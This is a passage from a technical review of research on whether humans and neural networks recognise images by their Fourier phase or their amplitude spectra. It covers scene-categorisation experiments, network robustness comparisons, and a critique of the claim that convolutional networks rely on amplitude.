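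A statistic called phase-only kurtosis predicted these differences well, with a correlation of 0.93 between predicted and measured thresholds. It measures how far the pixel values of a phase-only image consist of a few extremes among many values near the average. It is high for a picture with sparse, sharp features and near zero for a picture with random phases. Thomson and colleagues did not think the brain computes kurtosis, but suggested that it might respond to the same regularities by correlating the outputs of cells sensitive to the relative phases of different waves.

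Tadmor and Tolhurst argued in 1993 that both the amplitude and phase spectra may determine how a natural image looks. But appearance involves more than recognition. A portrait given another image's amplitude spectrum can look cloudy or streaked while the sitter remains easily recognisable.

People also recognise animals without help from amplitude. In related work that Wichmann and colleagues describe, Wichmann, Rosas and others gave 1,476 photographs the same average amplitude spectrum, so amplitude no longer distinguished them. Viewers still needed only 20 to 30 milliseconds to reach 75% correct, the same as with the original spectra. Girard and Koenig-Robert (2011), in *Ultra-Rapid Categorization of Fourier-Spectrum Equalized Natural Images*, similarly trained a rhesus macaque to look towards the picture with an animal in it. The macaque reached 67.5% and 76% correct on two sets of pictures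 with equalised spectra.

### The dispute over rapid scene categorisation

Recognising a type of scene might be different from finding an animal. Most beaches have a horizon, which puts a lot of amplitude into waves that vary vertically, and most city streets have tall buildings, which do the same for waves that vary horizontally. Oliva and Torralba (2001) built a computer model that used such information to sort scenes into eight categories, a task where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The model was right 86% of the time without any record of where in the picture the waves were strong, and 92% of the time with a rough record.

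Guyader, Chauvin and colleagues (2004), in *Image phase or amplitude?*, argued that people categorize scenes by amplitude. One reason they gave was that complex cells, the most numerous type in the primary visual cortex, respond to stripes of a given width and direction largely regardless of the stripes' exact position. Another was that a description of a category should leave out detail. Moving the objects in a scene around changes its phases much more than its amplitudes, so a typical amplitude spectrum might represent "beach" better than any particular set of phases.

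Their experiments used priming, in which a first image affects how fast people respond to a second. In the main experiment, 72 people saw a prime for 10 milliseconds, then a grey screen and a masking pattern, then a beach or city photograph for 20 milliseconds, and had to respond to the photograph as quickly as possible. With intact pictures as primes, responses averaged 379 milliseconds when the prime was from the same category as the photograph and 397 when it was not. Primes with the right amplitudes but random phases gave nearly the same benefit, at 395 and 410 milliseconds. Phase-only primes gave none, at 373 and 375.

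A second experiment, with ten people, used recombined images as primes. A prime with a beach's amplitudes and a city's phases would look like a city to anyone who had time to examine it, but people responded 17 milliseconds faster when the prime's amplitudes matched the target's category. This is good evidence that the brain picks up something like amplitude from a very brief image. However, the effect was limited to city photographs dominated by one direction. The recombined primes made no significant difference for cities with both strong horizontals and strong verticals.

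In the priming experiments, amplitude slightly sped up correct answers in a choice between two categories, which the researchers had picked because their spectra were very different. Every target was an intact photograph, and people made almost no errors, so the results also do not show that anyone can recognise a scene from its amplitudes.

Loschky, Sethi and colleagues (2007), in *The Importance of Information Localization in Scene Gist Recognition*, tested how well people recognise scenes when phase is randomised but amplitude is kept. They took 300 photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as deserts, markets and streets, and randomised the phases to six degrees. Each of 96 students saw one degree of randomisation. Students saw an image for between 12 and 200 milliseconds, then a category name, and answered whether the name fitted. Accuracy was 95% for intact scenes and fell steadily as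 randomisation increased. At 60% randomisation and above, it was between 50 and 53%, no better than guessing, even at the longest exposure.

*Localized information is necessary for scene categorization, including the Natural/Man-made distinction* (Loschky and Larson, 2008) tested whether amplitude is enough to tell natural scenes from man-made ones, a simpler choice than one among ten categories. The study used 160 students, 256 photographs and exposures of 24 milliseconds. Half of the students judged whether one of eight category names fitted the scene, and half judged whether the scene was natural or man-made. The natural/man-made task was the easier one with intact images, as expected, but the harder one with random phases. Randomizing the phases lowered sensitivity, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, from 0.97 to 0.53 for the natural/man-made task and from 0.93 to 0.62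 for the eight categories.

The reversal happened because students had a strong bias towards calling any phase-scrambled picture natural, and 15 of 16 did so for one scrambled tall building. Scrambling removes sharp edges, and Loschky and Larson inferred that people treat sharp edges as a sign of human construction. The bias hides whatever amplitude might contribute to the simpler task, so the score of 0.53 does not prove that people get no information from amplitude. The 0.62 for eight categories suggests that they get a little.

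Most of that seems to come from very few comparisons. Out of 28 possible pairs of categories, students could reliably tell scrambled images apart in both directions for only two, coasts versus tall buildings and open country versus tall buildings. The first pair is nearly the same as Guyader and colleagues' beach versus city, so the two groups' results are compatible. Amplitude can help people tell a scene with strong horizontals from one with strong verticals, but it helps little in telling a mountain from a forest.

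In *Rapid visual categorization of natural scene contexts with equalized amplitude spectrum* (2009), Joubert, Rousselet and colleagues asked people to classify photographs as natural or man-made after giving all the images the same luminance, contrast and amplitude spectrum. Their results suggested that amplitude may speed up categorisation when it is available. When they added phase noise to the equalised images, accuracy barely changed up to 50% noise and then dropped sharply to chance. People responded fastest when they detected something man-made, and increasingly answered "natural" as the noise grew, the same bias that Loschky and Larson had found. A 2006 eye-movement study, *The relation of phase noise and luminance contrast to overt attention*, also found that people's judgement that a picture showed a natural outdoor scene depended on phase noise in a highly non-linear way.

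### Amplitude as a cue to emotional tone

People can tell an upsetting picture from a neutral one in less than a tenth of a second, so this quick judgement might also rely on amplitude. In *The role of low-level image features in the affective categorization*, Rhodes, Ríos and colleagues (2019) first checked whether amplitude carries the necessary information. They summarised each picture by 80 numbers, its amplitude at 20 spatial frequencies in each of four directions, and trained a standard classifier on them. The classifier separated pictures of injury or disgusting things from neutral ones with about 70% accuracy.

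Then they tested 90 people, who saw each picture for about 33 milliseconds before a mask. One group saw intact pictures, a second saw pictures with amplitudes from another picture in the same category, and a third saw pictures with amplitudes from the opposite category. Any swap makes a picture look cloudy, but the edges were equally damaged in both sets of swapped pictures, as measured by phase congruency. Comparing the second and third groups therefore isolates the effect of whether the borrowed amplitudes indicated the correct category.

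If people used amplitude as a cue, the third group should have done worse than the second. Rhodes and colleagues concluded that people do not mainly use amplitude differences to judge emotional tone at a glance. Amplitude mattered largely through its interaction with phase, though they could not rule out a small separate role. Their classifier had shown that amplitude contained usable information, so a computer model's success with amplitude alone is weak evidence that people rely on it.

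### Recordings from the brain

Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005), in *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes*, found it only partly true that complex cells discard phase, an assumption on which part of the case for amplitude rested. They recorded from 36 complex cells and 14 simple cells in the primary visual cortex of anaesthetised cats.

For each cell they first worked out its preferred features, the small patterns of light and dark that drive it. Most of the complex cells they analysed had two, with about 90° of phase between them, much like the filter pair in the local energy model. The researchers then measured how strongly the cell responded to a feature as its contrast rose. For complex cells they fitted the curve

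$$r=r_0+\beta x^2$$

where $r$ is the firing rate, $r_0$ the rate without the feature, $x$ the feature's contrast and $\beta$ the cell's sensitivity. They did this for patches of natural images and for random patterns. Each random pattern had the same overall contrast as its natural counterpart and contained the preferred feature at the same contrast, so a cell that responded only to its feature would have had the same $\beta$ for both.

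Complex cells were markedly more sensitive to their features in natural images, while simple cells showed no difference. Felsen and colleagues also made synthetic images with either natural phases or natural power, which is amplitude squared, and traced the effect to the phases. A complex cell's response may not depend on the exact position of a stripe, yet still be stronger when the surrounding waves line up as they do in real scenes. The experiment used small patches and unconscious animals, so it does not show what people need for recognition. But it does rule out the simple argument that a cortex full of complex cells must work mainly from amplitude.

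Scalp recordings suggest that amplitude has some influence early on. Coggan, Baker and Andrews (2016), in *The Role of Visual and Semantic Properties*, recorded electrical activity at 64 points on the scalp while 19 people looked at pictures of bottles, faces and houses, each shown for 400 milliseconds. They saw phase-scrambled versions first, so that they would not know what the objects were. Intact pictures produced a different pattern of activity for each category from about 80 milliseconds after they appeared until at least 800. Scrambled pictures did so only from about 100 to 300 milliseconds.

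Activity for scrambled and intact pictures of the same category matched only between about 90 and 120 milliseconds. The match lasted longer when the researchers divided each picture into an 8×8 grid and scrambled each square separately. Like the patches of Morgan, Ross and Hayes, the grid preserves information about where the amplitudes are strong.

### Task, exposure time and stimulus

People lose most of their ability to recognise animals and scenes when an image's phase is randomised, however long they see the image. In every row of this table, guessing would give a score of 50%, or 0.5 on the sensitivity scale.

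| Study | Task | Exposure | Intact phase | Random phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wichmann and colleagues | Which of two pictures has an animal | 50 ms | Near 100% | Just above 50% |
| Loschky and colleagues | Whether one of ten scene names fits | 12–200 ms | 92–97% | 50–53% |
| Loschky and Larson | Whether one of eight scene names fits | 24 ms | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Loschky and Larson | Natural or man-made | 24 ms | 0.97 | 0.53 |

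Amplitude might still provide a fast first guess, which phase then corrects. The priming results fit this idea, and so does the brief match in brain activity at around 100 milliseconds, but other evidence on timing fits it less well. Loschky and colleagues also followed a briefly shown scene with a phase-scrambled mask. If early processing relied on the amplitudes typical of a category, the mask's effect should depend on whether its amplitudes came from the target itself or from another kind of scene, but it did not. For synthetic textures, *The effects of display time and eccentricity* reports that people began to detect damage to amplitude and damage to phase at the same point, once the display lasted more than 80 milliseconds. However, noticing that a texture has changed is a different task from naming a scene.

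Amplitude's contribution therefore looks more like a small bias than a separate way of recognising things. It speeds up some choices between categories with very different dominant directions, but people do well without it when the phases are intact, except with textures such as corduroy.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from removal tests, which do not show how people would choose if amplitude and phase indicated different categories. Guyader and colleagues created such a conflict only in their primes, and Rhodes and colleagues counted only the category of the image that supplied the phase as correct. Conflict tests that offer both source images' categories as possible answers became more important once researchers began giving people and neural networks the same altered images.

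## 2017 to 2021: people and networks tested on the same altered images

The first direct comparisons between people and networks were removal tests. Researchers distorted photographs, showed them to people in a laboratory, and ran the same kind of images through trained networks. They then compared how much accuracy fell for each. A group in Tübingen published early results in 2017 for distortions such as low contrast and added noise, then tested phase and amplitude in a second round of experiments.

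### Phase noise and equalised amplitude

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared people with three convolutional networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include more than a hundred breeds of dog, so the researchers grouped some of the classes into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. A network's answer was the category whose classes had the highest total probability. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

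People saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then a noise mask for another 200, and had 1.5 seconds to click on a category. The short exposure and the mask limit feedback between brain areas, and these networks have no such feedback.

Two of the study's 12 distortions separate phase from amplitude. For phase noise, the researchers followed Wichmann, Braun and Gegenfurtner (2006) and added a random angle between $-w$ and $+w$ to every phase. They raised $w$ from 0° to 180° in steps of 30°. For power equalisation, they gave every image the average amplitude spectrum of the whole test set. Six people took part in each experiment. In the phase noise experiment, each person saw 160 images at every noise level. In the power equalisation experiment, each saw 560 images with their original amplitudes and 560 with equalised ones.

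The images were greyscale, so overall tint could not serve as an amplitude cue. Clipping affected fewer than 0.04% of pixels, so the altered images had almost exactly the intended spectra.

People were more accurate than the networks under both distortions, but only "by a small margin". The paper plots these accuracies in graphs and does not give the exact numbers. People's lead was larger for blur, rotation and added pixel noise.

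People and networks differed more clearly in their errors. As distortions grew stronger, people continued to use all 16 categories about equally, while the networks increasingly favoured a few. With phase noise, ResNet-152 tended to label images "dog" or "bird" whatever they showed.

Geirhos and colleagues also trained new ResNet-50 networks on distorted images. Networks trained on a single distortion, including phase noise, beat people by a large margin on that distortion. ResNet-50 can therefore handle disturbed phases if it is trained on them. But the training images covered all the noise levels equally, so about one in seven had completely random phases. Training on those images rewarded learning anything that amplitude alone could predict, so the network's success does not show which component it used.

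The benefits of such training rarely carried over to other distortions. Networks trained on eight distortions at once handled all eight well, but scored only 11 to 14% on a type of pixel noise left out of their training. Networks trained on that noise scored above 70%.

### Animals, vehicles and partly random phase

A second comparison measured how much phase disturbance people and networks could tolerate. In *Do Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Use Visual Information Similarly*, De Cesarei, Cavicchi and colleagues (2021) asked 14 people and four networks to sort 576 colour photographs into animals and vehicles. The paper states that nobody had tested networks on altered phase before, although the 2018 study, which it cites, had done so.

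The networks were AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201, which have between 8 and 201 layers. All had been trained on ImageNet. The researchers adapted them to the new task with 3,130 other pictures of animals and vehicles. They did this ten times for each network and averaged the results.

There were three kinds of degradation: removing fine detail (low-pass filtering), removing coarse structure (high-pass filtering), and mixing the phases with random ones. For the mixing, they used a method called weighted mean phase. If $\phi$ is a wave's original phase, $\psi$ a random phase and $p$ the share of randomness, the usual formula for the new phase is

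$$\phi_{\mathrm{new}}=\mathrm{atan2}\big((1-p)\sin\phi+p\sin\psi,\;(1-p)\cos\phi+p\cos\psi\big)$$

This method represents the original phase as an arrow of length $1-p$ and the random phase as an arrow of length $p$, then takes the direction of their sum. Averaging the angles directly would give wrong answers, because 350° and 10° are only 20° apart but their average is 180°.

The networks classified every picture at 15 levels of randomness, from 15% to 85%. People saw each picture only once, for 800 milliseconds, at 40, 60, 65 or 70% randomness.

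To summarise the results, De Cesarei and colleagues fitted a curve to each set of accuracies and found where it crossed 80% correct, a point called the psychometric threshold. They used a Weibull curve, which for a choice between two answers usually has the form

$$P(x)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\left(1-e^{-(x/\alpha)^\beta}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the signal strength, such as the share of original phase; $\alpha$ sets the curve's position and $\beta$ its steepness. Accuracy rises from 50% (guessing) towards 100%, reaching 80% where $x=\alpha(\ln 2.5)^{1/\beta}$. A threshold is more informative than accuracy at a single level, because everyone does well on easy images and guesses on very hard ones.

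People tolerated more random phase than any of the networks:

| | Random phase at 80% correct | 95% interval | Correlation with original image |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58.4% | 53.4–60.4% | 0.38 |
| DenseNet-201 | 43.1% | 42.0–44.6% | 0.84 |
| ResNet-50 | 41.9% | 40.3–43.2% | 0.85 |
| VGG-16 | 37.0% | 35.5–38.9% | 0.91 |
| AlexNet | 33.7% | 31.7–35.8% | 0.93 |

The last column is not in the paper. It follows from averaging the cosine of the phase error over all possible random phases, as in the earlier calculation for uniform noise:

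$$\rho(p)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi}\frac{(1-p)+p\cos t}{\sqrt{(1-p)^2+p^2+2p(1-p)\cos t}}\,dt$$

The gap looks much wider in the correlations than in the percentages. When the randomness $p$ is below 50%, the original arrow is longer than the random one, so no phase can shift by more than $\arcsin\frac{p}{1-p}$. This limit is about 31° at AlexNet's threshold and about 49° at DenseNet-201's. Above 50%, the random arrow is longer and can shift a phase by any angle, so the correlation drops quickly.

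Based on the correlations, the human threshold is equivalent to uniform phase noise of about ±124°, which agrees well with Wichmann, Braun and Gegenfurtner's finding that people were still at least 75% correct at ±120°. The network thresholds are equivalent to between about ±37° and ±58°.

This gap looks larger than the "small margin" of 2018, and the procedure may explain part of the difference. People had 800 milliseconds with no mask, which is long enough for eye movements and feedback in the brain to contribute, while the networks processed each image in a single pass. The human threshold is less certain than the networks' because it falls between 40% and 60% randomness, where people saw no images. But the lower end of its interval is well above the highest network threshold, and every network was significantly less accurate than people at 40, 60 and 65% randomness.

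De Cesarei and colleagues also checked whether people and networks got the same pictures right. Some agreement is inevitable. If people are right on a share $a_h$ of the pictures and a network on a share $a_c$, and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share

$$a_ha_c+(1-a_h)(1-a_c)$$

At 65% and 70% randomness, all four networks agreed with people more often than this. Some pictures evidently stayed easier than others for both networks and people, so both may have been using some of the same remaining information.

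### Whitening the images

High-pass filtering produced the largest difference between people and networks. The paper's thresholds appear to be base-2 logarithms of spatial frequency. If so, people were still 80% correct when the filter removed everything below about 65 cycles per image, while the networks fell below 80% once the cut-off passed 11 to 14 cycles.

De Cesarei and colleagues suspected that the natural $1/f$ slope was responsible. The early stages of human vision are thought to compensate for it by amplifying high frequencies. The researchers imitated this by whitening all the pictures used to adapt or test the networks.

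Whitening raised the networks' high-pass cut-offs to between about 22 and 38 cycles per image, much closer to the human figure. It also made them somewhat worse at recognising blurred pictures. Their tolerance of random phase hardly changed:

| | Original images | Whitened images |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-201 | 43.1% | 42.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 41.9% | 39.5% |
| VGG-16 | 37.0% | 36.7% |
| AlexNet | 33.7% | 29.3% |

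All four thresholds fell slightly, and AlexNet's fell the most. The relative strength of the frequencies in the networks' input therefore largely explained their difficulty with fine detail, but not their sensitivity to phase errors.

De Cesarei and colleagues whitened their pictures by multiplying every spectrum by the same rising curve. This preserved the amplitude differences between pictures, which the whitening that produces a phase-only image removes. If one picture had twice as much amplitude as another at some frequency before whitening, it still had twice as much afterwards. A network could still use those differences, so the experiment does not show how well it would do without them. Power equalisation tests this by removing the differences.

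### What the removal tests imply

Phase scrambling leaves the amplitude spectrum intact, so a classifier that relied only on that spectrum would give the same answer to an image and its scrambled version, and its accuracy would not change. All seven networks in these two studies lost accuracy when phase was scrambled, so none of them classified images by amplitude spectrum alone. The four networks that De Cesarei and colleagues tested failed at levels of phase error that people handled easily.

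In 2018 the networks did only slightly worse than people on power-equalised images, which supports the same conclusion. A network that depended heavily on differences in amplitude between categories should have done much worse than people, who recognise animals just as fast without those differences.

These results rule out the most extreme version of Chen and colleagues' 2021 claim that convolutional networks rely on amplitude. They are compatible with weaker versions, for three reasons.

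Scrambling phase can add misleading evidence as well as remove useful evidence. The imaginary points-based classifier in the first section still worked on scrambled images because random phases favoured no category. Real networks behave differently, as ResNet-152's bias towards "dog" and "bird" shows. If random phases produce something like fur or feathers, this could outweigh amplitude evidence that would otherwise have been enough. A fall in accuracy therefore shows that phase affects the answer, but not that it usually matters more than amplitude.

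Scrambling the phases of a whole image also destroys its pattern of local amplitude. In a photograph of a striped animal against a clear sky, for example, the fine detail is concentrated on the animal. Scrambling spreads this detail across the picture while leaving the overall amplitude spectrum unchanged. A network that measured only the amplitudes within small patches would therefore fail the test, even though it ignored the phases within each patch. Convolutional networks could plausibly work this way. Baker, Wilder and Elder (2024), in *Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase*, note that ImageNet-trained networks seem to favour local features even of an object's outline, whereas people are highly sensitive to its global shape. Scrambling each patch separately would test local phase more directly.

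The ResNet-50 that learned to handle phase noise shows that much of the networks' failure comes from unfamiliarity with scrambled images. People are unfamiliar with such images too, so the comparison still shows a real difference in robustness between people and networks trained on ordinary photographs. That difference is not a fixed limit of convolutional networks.

### Larger models and the remaining gap

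By 2021 the best models were more accurate than people on both the phase-noise and power-equalisation tests. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered images. They collected new human data because the 2018 study had shown different images to different people, which made it impossible to compare errors image by image. Four people took the phase-noise test and four the power-equalisation test, with 1,120 trials each.

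People's average accuracy was below 20% at ±150° and ±180° of phase noise, so the researchers left those levels out of the models' scores. Images at ±150° still have an average correlation of 0.19 with the originals, but that is evidently too little for people to recognize most of them when they see each image for only 200 milliseconds and choose from 16 possible answers.

The leading models beat people on 12 of the 17 tests, including phase noise and power equalisation. People still did better on the other five, which included sketches, silhouettes and blurred images. Like the 2018 paper, the paper shows accuracy on each test only in graphs, but it gives averages over all 17. ResNet-50 averaged 56%, and Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained with 300 million additional images, averaged 83%.

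The amount of training data mattered most. In a statistical analysis of all 52 models, training on larger datasets strongly predicted higher accuracy, but using a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network made no significant difference on its own. Strong adversarial training reduced accuracy. A ResNet-50 averaged 54.5% on the 17 tests without adversarial training and 50.1% with the strongest adversarial training.

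Higher accuracy did not make the models' mistakes more human on these two tests. The researchers measured this with error consistency, also known as Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\mathrm{obs}}-p_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the share of images that a person and a model both get right or both get wrong, and $p_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors are unrelated. For example, if each is right on 80% of images, they would agree on 68% by chance. If they agree on 80%, then $\kappa$ is $0.12/0.32$, or about 0.38. More accurate models also had more human-like errors on sketches and silhouettes, but not on images with phase noise or equalised amplitude.

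Recent models continue this pattern, but few studies report their results on phase separately. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) reanalyses the 2018 human data alongside the same three networks and versions of ResNet-50 trained on distorted images. Newer benchmarks use other distortions, such as the mosaics and stickers in *LAION-C* (2025).

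*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on larger models, using the same 17 tests as in 2021. People averaged 72% correct. OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a vision transformer trained on captioned images from the web, averaged 78%, and the much larger ViT-22B averaged 80%. These models have therefore closed the gap in overall accuracy, but not the gap in errors. Error consistency was 0.43 between one person and another, but only 0.28 between people and ViT-H-14 and 0.26 between people and ViT-22B.

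Blurring the test images made OpenCLIP's errors more like people's. Error consistency rose from 0.28 to 0.37, with gains on all 17 tests, including phase noise and power equalisation. A Gaussian blur weakens high frequencies without changing phases, so at least part of the difference in errors came from the model's use of fine detail. Wolff and colleagues argue that the blur helps because it approximates what people can see in 200 milliseconds, during which the eye and brain pick up little fine detail.

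Some of the original gap also came from the model's higher accuracy. A model that makes no mistakes cannot share any with people, so its error consistency is zero. Blurring lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to the human average of 72%, but its error consistency with people was still below the 0.43 measured between people.

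## 2021 to 2023: the claim that convolutional networks rely on amplitude

The claim that convolutional networks rely on amplitude comes mainly from Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Amplitude-Phase Recombination*. They linked this reliance to the networks' fragility because noise and other common corruptions easily disturb amplitude. The phase-scrambling tests had already shown that networks do not use amplitude alone, but they did not show whether networks follow amplitude when it conflicts with phase.

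### The swapped pictures

The best-known example in the paper combines the phase of a revolver photograph with the amplitude of a jigsaw puzzle image. A person can make out the revolver, but a convolutional network classified the image as a jigsaw puzzle. Chen and colleagues concluded that amplitude had "almost entirely determined" the network's output.

They also swapped amplitudes between small pictures and showed the results to an All Convolutional Network, whose layers are all convolutional. In two pairs of CIFAR-10 test images, the network labelled the originals correctly, and swapping the amplitudes swapped the labels. Two more pairs came from SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. The network had not learned digits, so none of its classes was correct, but it still labelled the photographs with high confidence, and swapping the amplitudes swapped those labels too.

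These pictures show that amplitude can outweigh phase, but not how often it does. The caption describes the pairs as "selected", and neither the paper nor its appendix reports how many swaps changed a prediction. CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images make about 50 million pairs, so a network whose predictions followed phase 99% of the time could still produce many examples like these.

The revolver and the jigsaw may also be a pair that unusually favours the claim. A jigsaw puzzle often fills the frame with a repeating pattern, like the corduroy whose amplitudes can obscure a portrait. The network may also be using colour, because swapping amplitudes channel by channel also swaps the pictures' average colours.

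Chen and colleagues did not test people on these images. They relied on earlier work and on their own judgement that the objects remained visible. That judgement is less secure for 32×32-pixel images. Tan, Kawamoto and Kera (2023) described similar recombined images as "challenging to recognize" for a human in *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness*.

Later papers sometimes treated the revolver picture as a general finding. In 2022, Tan and colleagues took it to indicate that amplitude "generally" determines the predictions of convolutional networks. By 2023 they had weakened this to "sometimes", again using a single image as their new example. It combined a bird's phase with a frog's amplitude, and a ResNet-18 classified it as a frog. In *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, Yıldırım (2026) measured how often predictions matched the image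 that supplied the phase, using 2,488 image pairs. In two networks that filter images in the Fourier domain, this happened only about 14% of the time.

### Training on parts of the spectrum

Chen and colleagues then looked for evidence that did not depend on selected examples. They made four versions of each CIFAR-10 image's amplitude spectrum, one with all frequencies and the others with only the low, intermediate or high frequencies. They did the same for phase, paired each amplitude version with each phase version, and trained a ResNet-18 on each of the 16 combinations.

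Networks did better when amplitude and phase came from the same frequency band than when they came from different bands. Chen and colleagues inferred that networks can use both components. They also found that accuracy varied more when they restricted amplitude than when they restricted phase, and concluded that training "more relies on the amplitude spectrum and neglects the phase spectrum".

The second conclusion does not follow, because the two restrictions remove different amounts of information. An amplitude of zero would delete a wave completely, so the researchers replaced every missing amplitude with 1. This is usually close to deleting it anyway. With the transform defined in the first section and brightness running from 0 to 1, a wave of amplitude 1 in a 32×32 image has a height of

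$$\frac{2A}{N^2}=\frac{2}{1024}\approx 0.002$$

or about half of one brightness step out of 255. A wave that faint carries almost no usable phase either. Restricting amplitude to one band therefore removes most of the phase information outside the band as well.

Restricting phase does much less damage. Chen and colleagues also replaced missing phases with 1 radian (about 57°), but left the amplitudes at full strength. A network with no preference for either component would probably lose more accuracy from the amplitude restriction, because that restriction removes both kinds of information. The size of the imbalance depends on how the researchers scaled the pixels and the transform, which they do not specify.

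This was also a training test, so it does not reveal which component a ResNet-18 uses after training on ordinary photographs.

### High frequency is not the same as amplitude

Chen and colleagues next added imperceptible Gaussian noise to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They plotted the images' high-frequency amplitudes before and after with t-SNE, a method that arranges complex data on a flat plot so that similar items are close together. The noisy and clean images formed different distributions. In the appendix, they report a similar difference for adversarial images in the intermediate and high frequency bands, but not in the low band.

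This comparison did not test any network. The plots show that noise changes amplitude, but not whether that change makes a network fail. There are no matching plots for phase, although the argument depends on the corruption preserving phase.

Noise changes phase as well as amplitude, because adding noise to an image adds a random complex number to each Fourier coefficient. If that number is half as large as the coefficient, it can shift the phase by up to 30°, and if it is larger than the coefficient, by any angle. Gaussian noise is about equally strong at every frequency, but the waves in a photograph get weaker as frequency rises, so the high-frequency waves have the largest errors in both phase and relative amplitude. A Gaussian blur fits the theory better, since it weakens waves without shifting them.

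A second set of plots compared CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 other classes. The amplitudes overlapped in every band. Chen and colleagues suggested that networks are overconfident about images from unfamiliar classes because the amplitudes are similar to those of the training images. But the overlap is also evidence against their main claim. If amplitude spectra barely differ between classes, a network that depended on them could not classify CIFAR-10 as well as networks do. The plots can't show how much the spectra differ, because t-SNE ignores the class labels and may hide differences that a trained network could find.

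The paper repeatedly moves from "networks use high frequencies" to "networks use amplitude". For the first claim, it cites *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019). Wang and colleagues split each image's Fourier coefficients by their distance $r$ from zero frequency, and both parts kept their amplitudes and phases. In eight CIFAR-10 examples, a ResNet-18 correctly classified the original and the high-frequency version but misclassified the low-frequency version, which looks almost the same as the original to a person.

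Those examples concern the width of the stripes a network responds to, not whether it responds to the stripes' strength or position. If anything, a high-frequency image is closer to a phase-only image, which Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues described in 1979 as looking high-pass filtered.

Wang and colleagues also trained networks on one half of the split and tested them on ordinary images, with random guessing at 10%:

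| Cut-off radius | Accuracy after training on low frequencies | Accuracy after training on high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

The smallest radius keeps only about 50 of the 1,024 frequencies, yet a network trained on those reached 61.7% accuracy. The networks trained on high frequencies were tested on images full of low frequencies that were absent from their training data, so their scores understate what they learned. Still, the results don't suggest that high frequencies are the main source of a network's accuracy. Wang and colleagues proposed that networks learn low frequencies first and later gain some extra accuracy by learning high ones.

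### The assumptions and corollaries

From these observations, Chen and colleagues assumed that a convolutional network without special training tends to perceive amplitude more than phase. They also assumed that this dependence on amplitude may explain both the failures on corrupted images and the overconfidence about unfamiliar classes. These assumptions are the claims at issue, so they need independent support. The evidence so far consists of the selected swaps, the band experiment and the plots.

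Each assumption leads to a corollary. According to the first corollary, there is some image $x$ for which the network cannot give a reliable answer when its amplitude changes by an amount within a bound $\epsilon$:

$$\hat{x}=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big((A_x+\epsilon)\,e^{iP_x}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse transform. The second corollary is that there are two images, $x_1$ from a familiar class and $x_2$ from an unfamiliar one, such that the network confidently assigns the class of $x_1$ to an image with the amplitude of $x_1$ and the phase of $x_2$.

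Both corollaries are only claims that an example exists. One failure among millions of images would make either true, so a network that usually relied on phase would satisfy them as easily as one that usually relied on amplitude. The corollaries also do not follow from the first assumption, because a general tendency does not guarantee any particular failure. Chen and colleagues omit the proof as "a direct outcome of the previous discussion", and offer the swapped pictures as confirmation of the second corollary.

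They cite earlier proofs for the first corollary, including the work of Wang and colleagues, whose corollary has a similar form but a sounder argument. Wang and colleagues assumed that people see only an image's low frequencies, and that for some image the network's answer changes when the high frequencies are removed. The original and filtered versions look the same to a person, so the network must be wrong about at least one of them. If the permitted change is large enough to include the filtered version, the network can't be both accurate and robust on that image. The argument is valid because it assumes that such an image exists. However, it concerns removing entire waves, and proves nothing about amplitude in particular.

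Chen and colleagues also argued mathematically that phase should hold the structure of an image. The real part $R$ of a Fourier coefficient compares the brightness under a wave's light stripes with the brightness under its dark stripes. The imaginary part $I$ does the same after shifting the stripes by a quarter of a cycle. They called these four sets of stripes "templates" and argued that the phase spectrum contains all of them, because phase depends on the ratio $I/R$.

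But the amplitude, $\sqrt{R^2+I^2}$, depends on the same templates. The templates are also identical for every image of a given size, so their presence cannot distinguish a revolver from a jigsaw. Phase describes the balance between $R$ and $I$, and amplitude describes their combined size. Phase is important for edges because of how it lines up across many frequencies, but the template argument treats each frequency separately.

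### Varying the weight of the labels

In the paper's last experiment on this question, a ResNet-18 learned from recombined images with two output layers, one to name the phase donor's class and one to name the amplitude donor's. The training loss was

$$\lambda\,\ell(f_P(\bar{x}),y_P)+(1-\lambda)\,\ell(f_A(\bar{x}),y_A)$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the recombined image, $f_P$ and $f_A$ are the two outputs, and $y_P$ and $y_A$ are the donors' classes. The final answer combined the two outputs with the same weights, $\lambda f_P+(1-\lambda)f_A$. As $\lambda$ rose, so that phase counted for more, accuracy improved, especially on corrupted images. The network also became better at detecting images from unfamiliar classes.

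Chen and colleagues took this as further proof of their corollaries. The result is good evidence that the phase donor's label is the better one to train on, which matters for APR as a training method. But ordinary networks never see recombined images in training, so we can infer little about them from this result. Also, when the weight $\lambda$ is small, the phase output gets little training and has little influence on the answer, so the experiment cannot separate what the network learned from how the researchers combined its outputs.

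### Training on phase or amplitude alone

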